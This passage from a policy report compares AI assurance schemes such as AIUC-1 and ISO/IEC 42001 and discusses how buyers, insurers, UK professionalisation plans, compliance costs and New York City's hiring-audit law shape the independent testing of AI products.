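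In autumn 2026, AIUC and the US accountants' body announced a joint offering of AIUC-1 and SOC 2. Desai considers it a promising step but warns that good methods can't make up for an assessor who lacks expertise or independence. Accountants, AIUC and Desai's own firm could all earn money from wider use of such certificates. The tests may still be good, but evidence that certified agents cause fewer problems than uncertified ones would be more persuasive than recommendations from any of the three.

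#### ISO/IEC 42001

Under ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, auditors certify an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures it uses to assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and deal with problems. An auditor might ask the bank for its list of AI systems, the risk assessment for its assistant and proof that someone reads customers' complaints. All of these could be in order even if the assistant quotes the wrong overdraft fee.

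| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | How an organisation manages AI | A particular AI agent and the controls around it |
| Who wrote it | International standards bodies | A start-up that also arranges insurance |
| Does the auditor need to test the product? | No | Yes, or rely on tests by another outsider |
| How often | A visit each year and full renewal every three years | Technical tests every quarter |
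| A bank with ten agents needs | One certificate | Tests of all ten |
| What it can miss | A well-managed product that still fails | Poor management that hasn't yet caused a failure in a test |

The two certificates complement each other. A management audit can show that the bank would notice a new base model and order a retest. A product test can then show whether the assistant still works after the change. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Desai's firm, Schellman, in January 2025. The certificate is useful evidence about how the company is run, but it doesn't measure how often Claude makes mistakes.

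#### Certificates and the number of products

Reliable totals are hard to find for either scheme, but an older certificate gives some idea of how quickly they might spread. ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, was first published in 2005. In 2022, 17 years later, ISO's survey counted about 71,500 valid certificates. Organisational certification can therefore reach tens of thousands of companies, but it may take a long time unless customers insist on it.

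Certifying products would take far more work. If 100,000 products each had AIUC-1's quarterly tests, evaluators would have to run 400,000 tests a year. If each test took 50 to 100 hours, as was common in Singapore's pilot, the work would occupy about 11,000 to 23,000 people full-time. Automation could greatly reduce this, but buyers would then need to know how much of each test was automated.

A thousand certified products would be only 1% of the assumed market. That might still be worthwhile if they were the products that most needed an outside test. But companies seek voluntary certification mostly because customers ask for it, so the first certified products will probably be agents sold to large businesses, whatever risk they pose.

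### Can buyers and insurers create demand?

Even where no law requires testing, a large buyer can refuse to sign a contract until someone has tested the product. SOC 2 became routine among American software companies this way. A government can do the same on a larger scale.

The main US government rules so far allow internal testing. In April 2025, the White House budget office's Memorandum M-25-21 told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. High-impact AI is AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people, such as whether someone receives a benefit. The tests have to reflect the conditions in which the agency will use the product, which favours product tests over base-model scores. But an agency can do the testing itself, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements in some cases.

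Procurement requirements also cover only the products that organisations buy from someone else. The bank built its own assistant, so there was no buyer to require a test report. Ordinary customers have little power to demand one before using the assistant.

Insurers' requirements can apply to products like this one, because the bank wants protection against claims no matter who built the assistant. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI that performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the product first, so it needs some kind of test. In January 2026, US insurers gained standard clauses for excluding claims about generative AI from general business policies. A company that finds such a clause in its renewal has a reason to ask how to get the cover back.

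Insurance works less well for small, common mistakes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 after the airline's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about a refund. No airline would buy insurance or a week of testing to avoid one such payment. The same mistake with 10,000 passengers could cost the airline more than C$8 million, but only if all of them noticed and complained.

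Insurance also covers only harms the company might have to pay for. If the assistant gave slightly worse advice to customers with foreign names, few of them could prove it, so an insurer would have little reason to look for the problem. Lawmakers and consumer groups are better placed to demand tests for such problems.

### The UK's plan for a profession

The UK is trying to increase the supply of good assurance before requiring anyone to buy it. In a 2024 market study, its technology department counted 524 firms that sold some form of AI assurance in the country, of which 84 specialised in it. The 524 firms employed about 12,600 people in this work. That is far more than the few hundred who test frontier models for safety, but the UK total includes consultants who write policies, staff at firms that sell monitoring software, and others who may never have tried to make a chatbot fail.

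Under the department's 2025 roadmap, a group of professional bodies and other organisations would write the planned code of ethics and skills framework. Formal registration or certification could follow later. The group would also work out what information an assurer needs from a client, which is sensible because even a skilled evaluator can't do much with only marketing material.

This approach avoids writing poor test methods into law, but giving evaluators a professional title doesn't create demand for tests. If the bank has no reason to buy a test, better-qualified evaluators will mostly serve the companies that already wanted one, and the worst products will remain untested.

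### Are the costs worth it?

A required test is harder on small companies because the price depends more on the product than on the company's revenue. At the rates estimated for Singapore-style tests, four tests a year would cost between $9,000 and $140,000. A large bank could easily absorb either amount. A start-up with revenue of $500,000 would spend 2% of it at the low end and 28% at the high end, which could put the company out of business.

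When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance costs to be fairly modest. Its impact assessment estimated that a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 would need another €6,000–7,000 to meet the requirements and €3,000–7,500 for verification, which together add roughly 5–9% to the system's cost. These figures predate the final rules and exclude the cost of setting up a quality management system, which can be much higher for a company that has none.

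The European Union allows small and medium-sized companies to use simpler documents and a management system suited to their size. This lowers the cost of paperwork without dropping the safety requirements. Desai similarly wants the demands on a company to match the risk. Size is a poor measure of that risk, though, because a company with three employees can have a million users. A cheaper test with a published protocol would help such a company more than an exemption would, and would also protect its users.

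The other common objection is that companies will treat the test as a formality. New York City's hiring law provides the best evidence because it already applies to products. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias each year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

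These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law, which covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply can publish nothing, and outsiders can't tell this apart from a violation. The audit mainly compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, so a tool that chose candidates almost at random could pass easily.

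A broader audit would be harder to write into law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are still very difficult to build, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. This tempts lawmakers to require whatever auditors can easily count. For the bank's assistant, a better rule would name a few outcomes, such as keeping balances private and quoting the right fees, and let a technical body update the tests. The New York experience suggests that every company the rule might cover should have to state publicly whether it thinks the rule applies, and why. That would cost very little and give a regulator a list to check.
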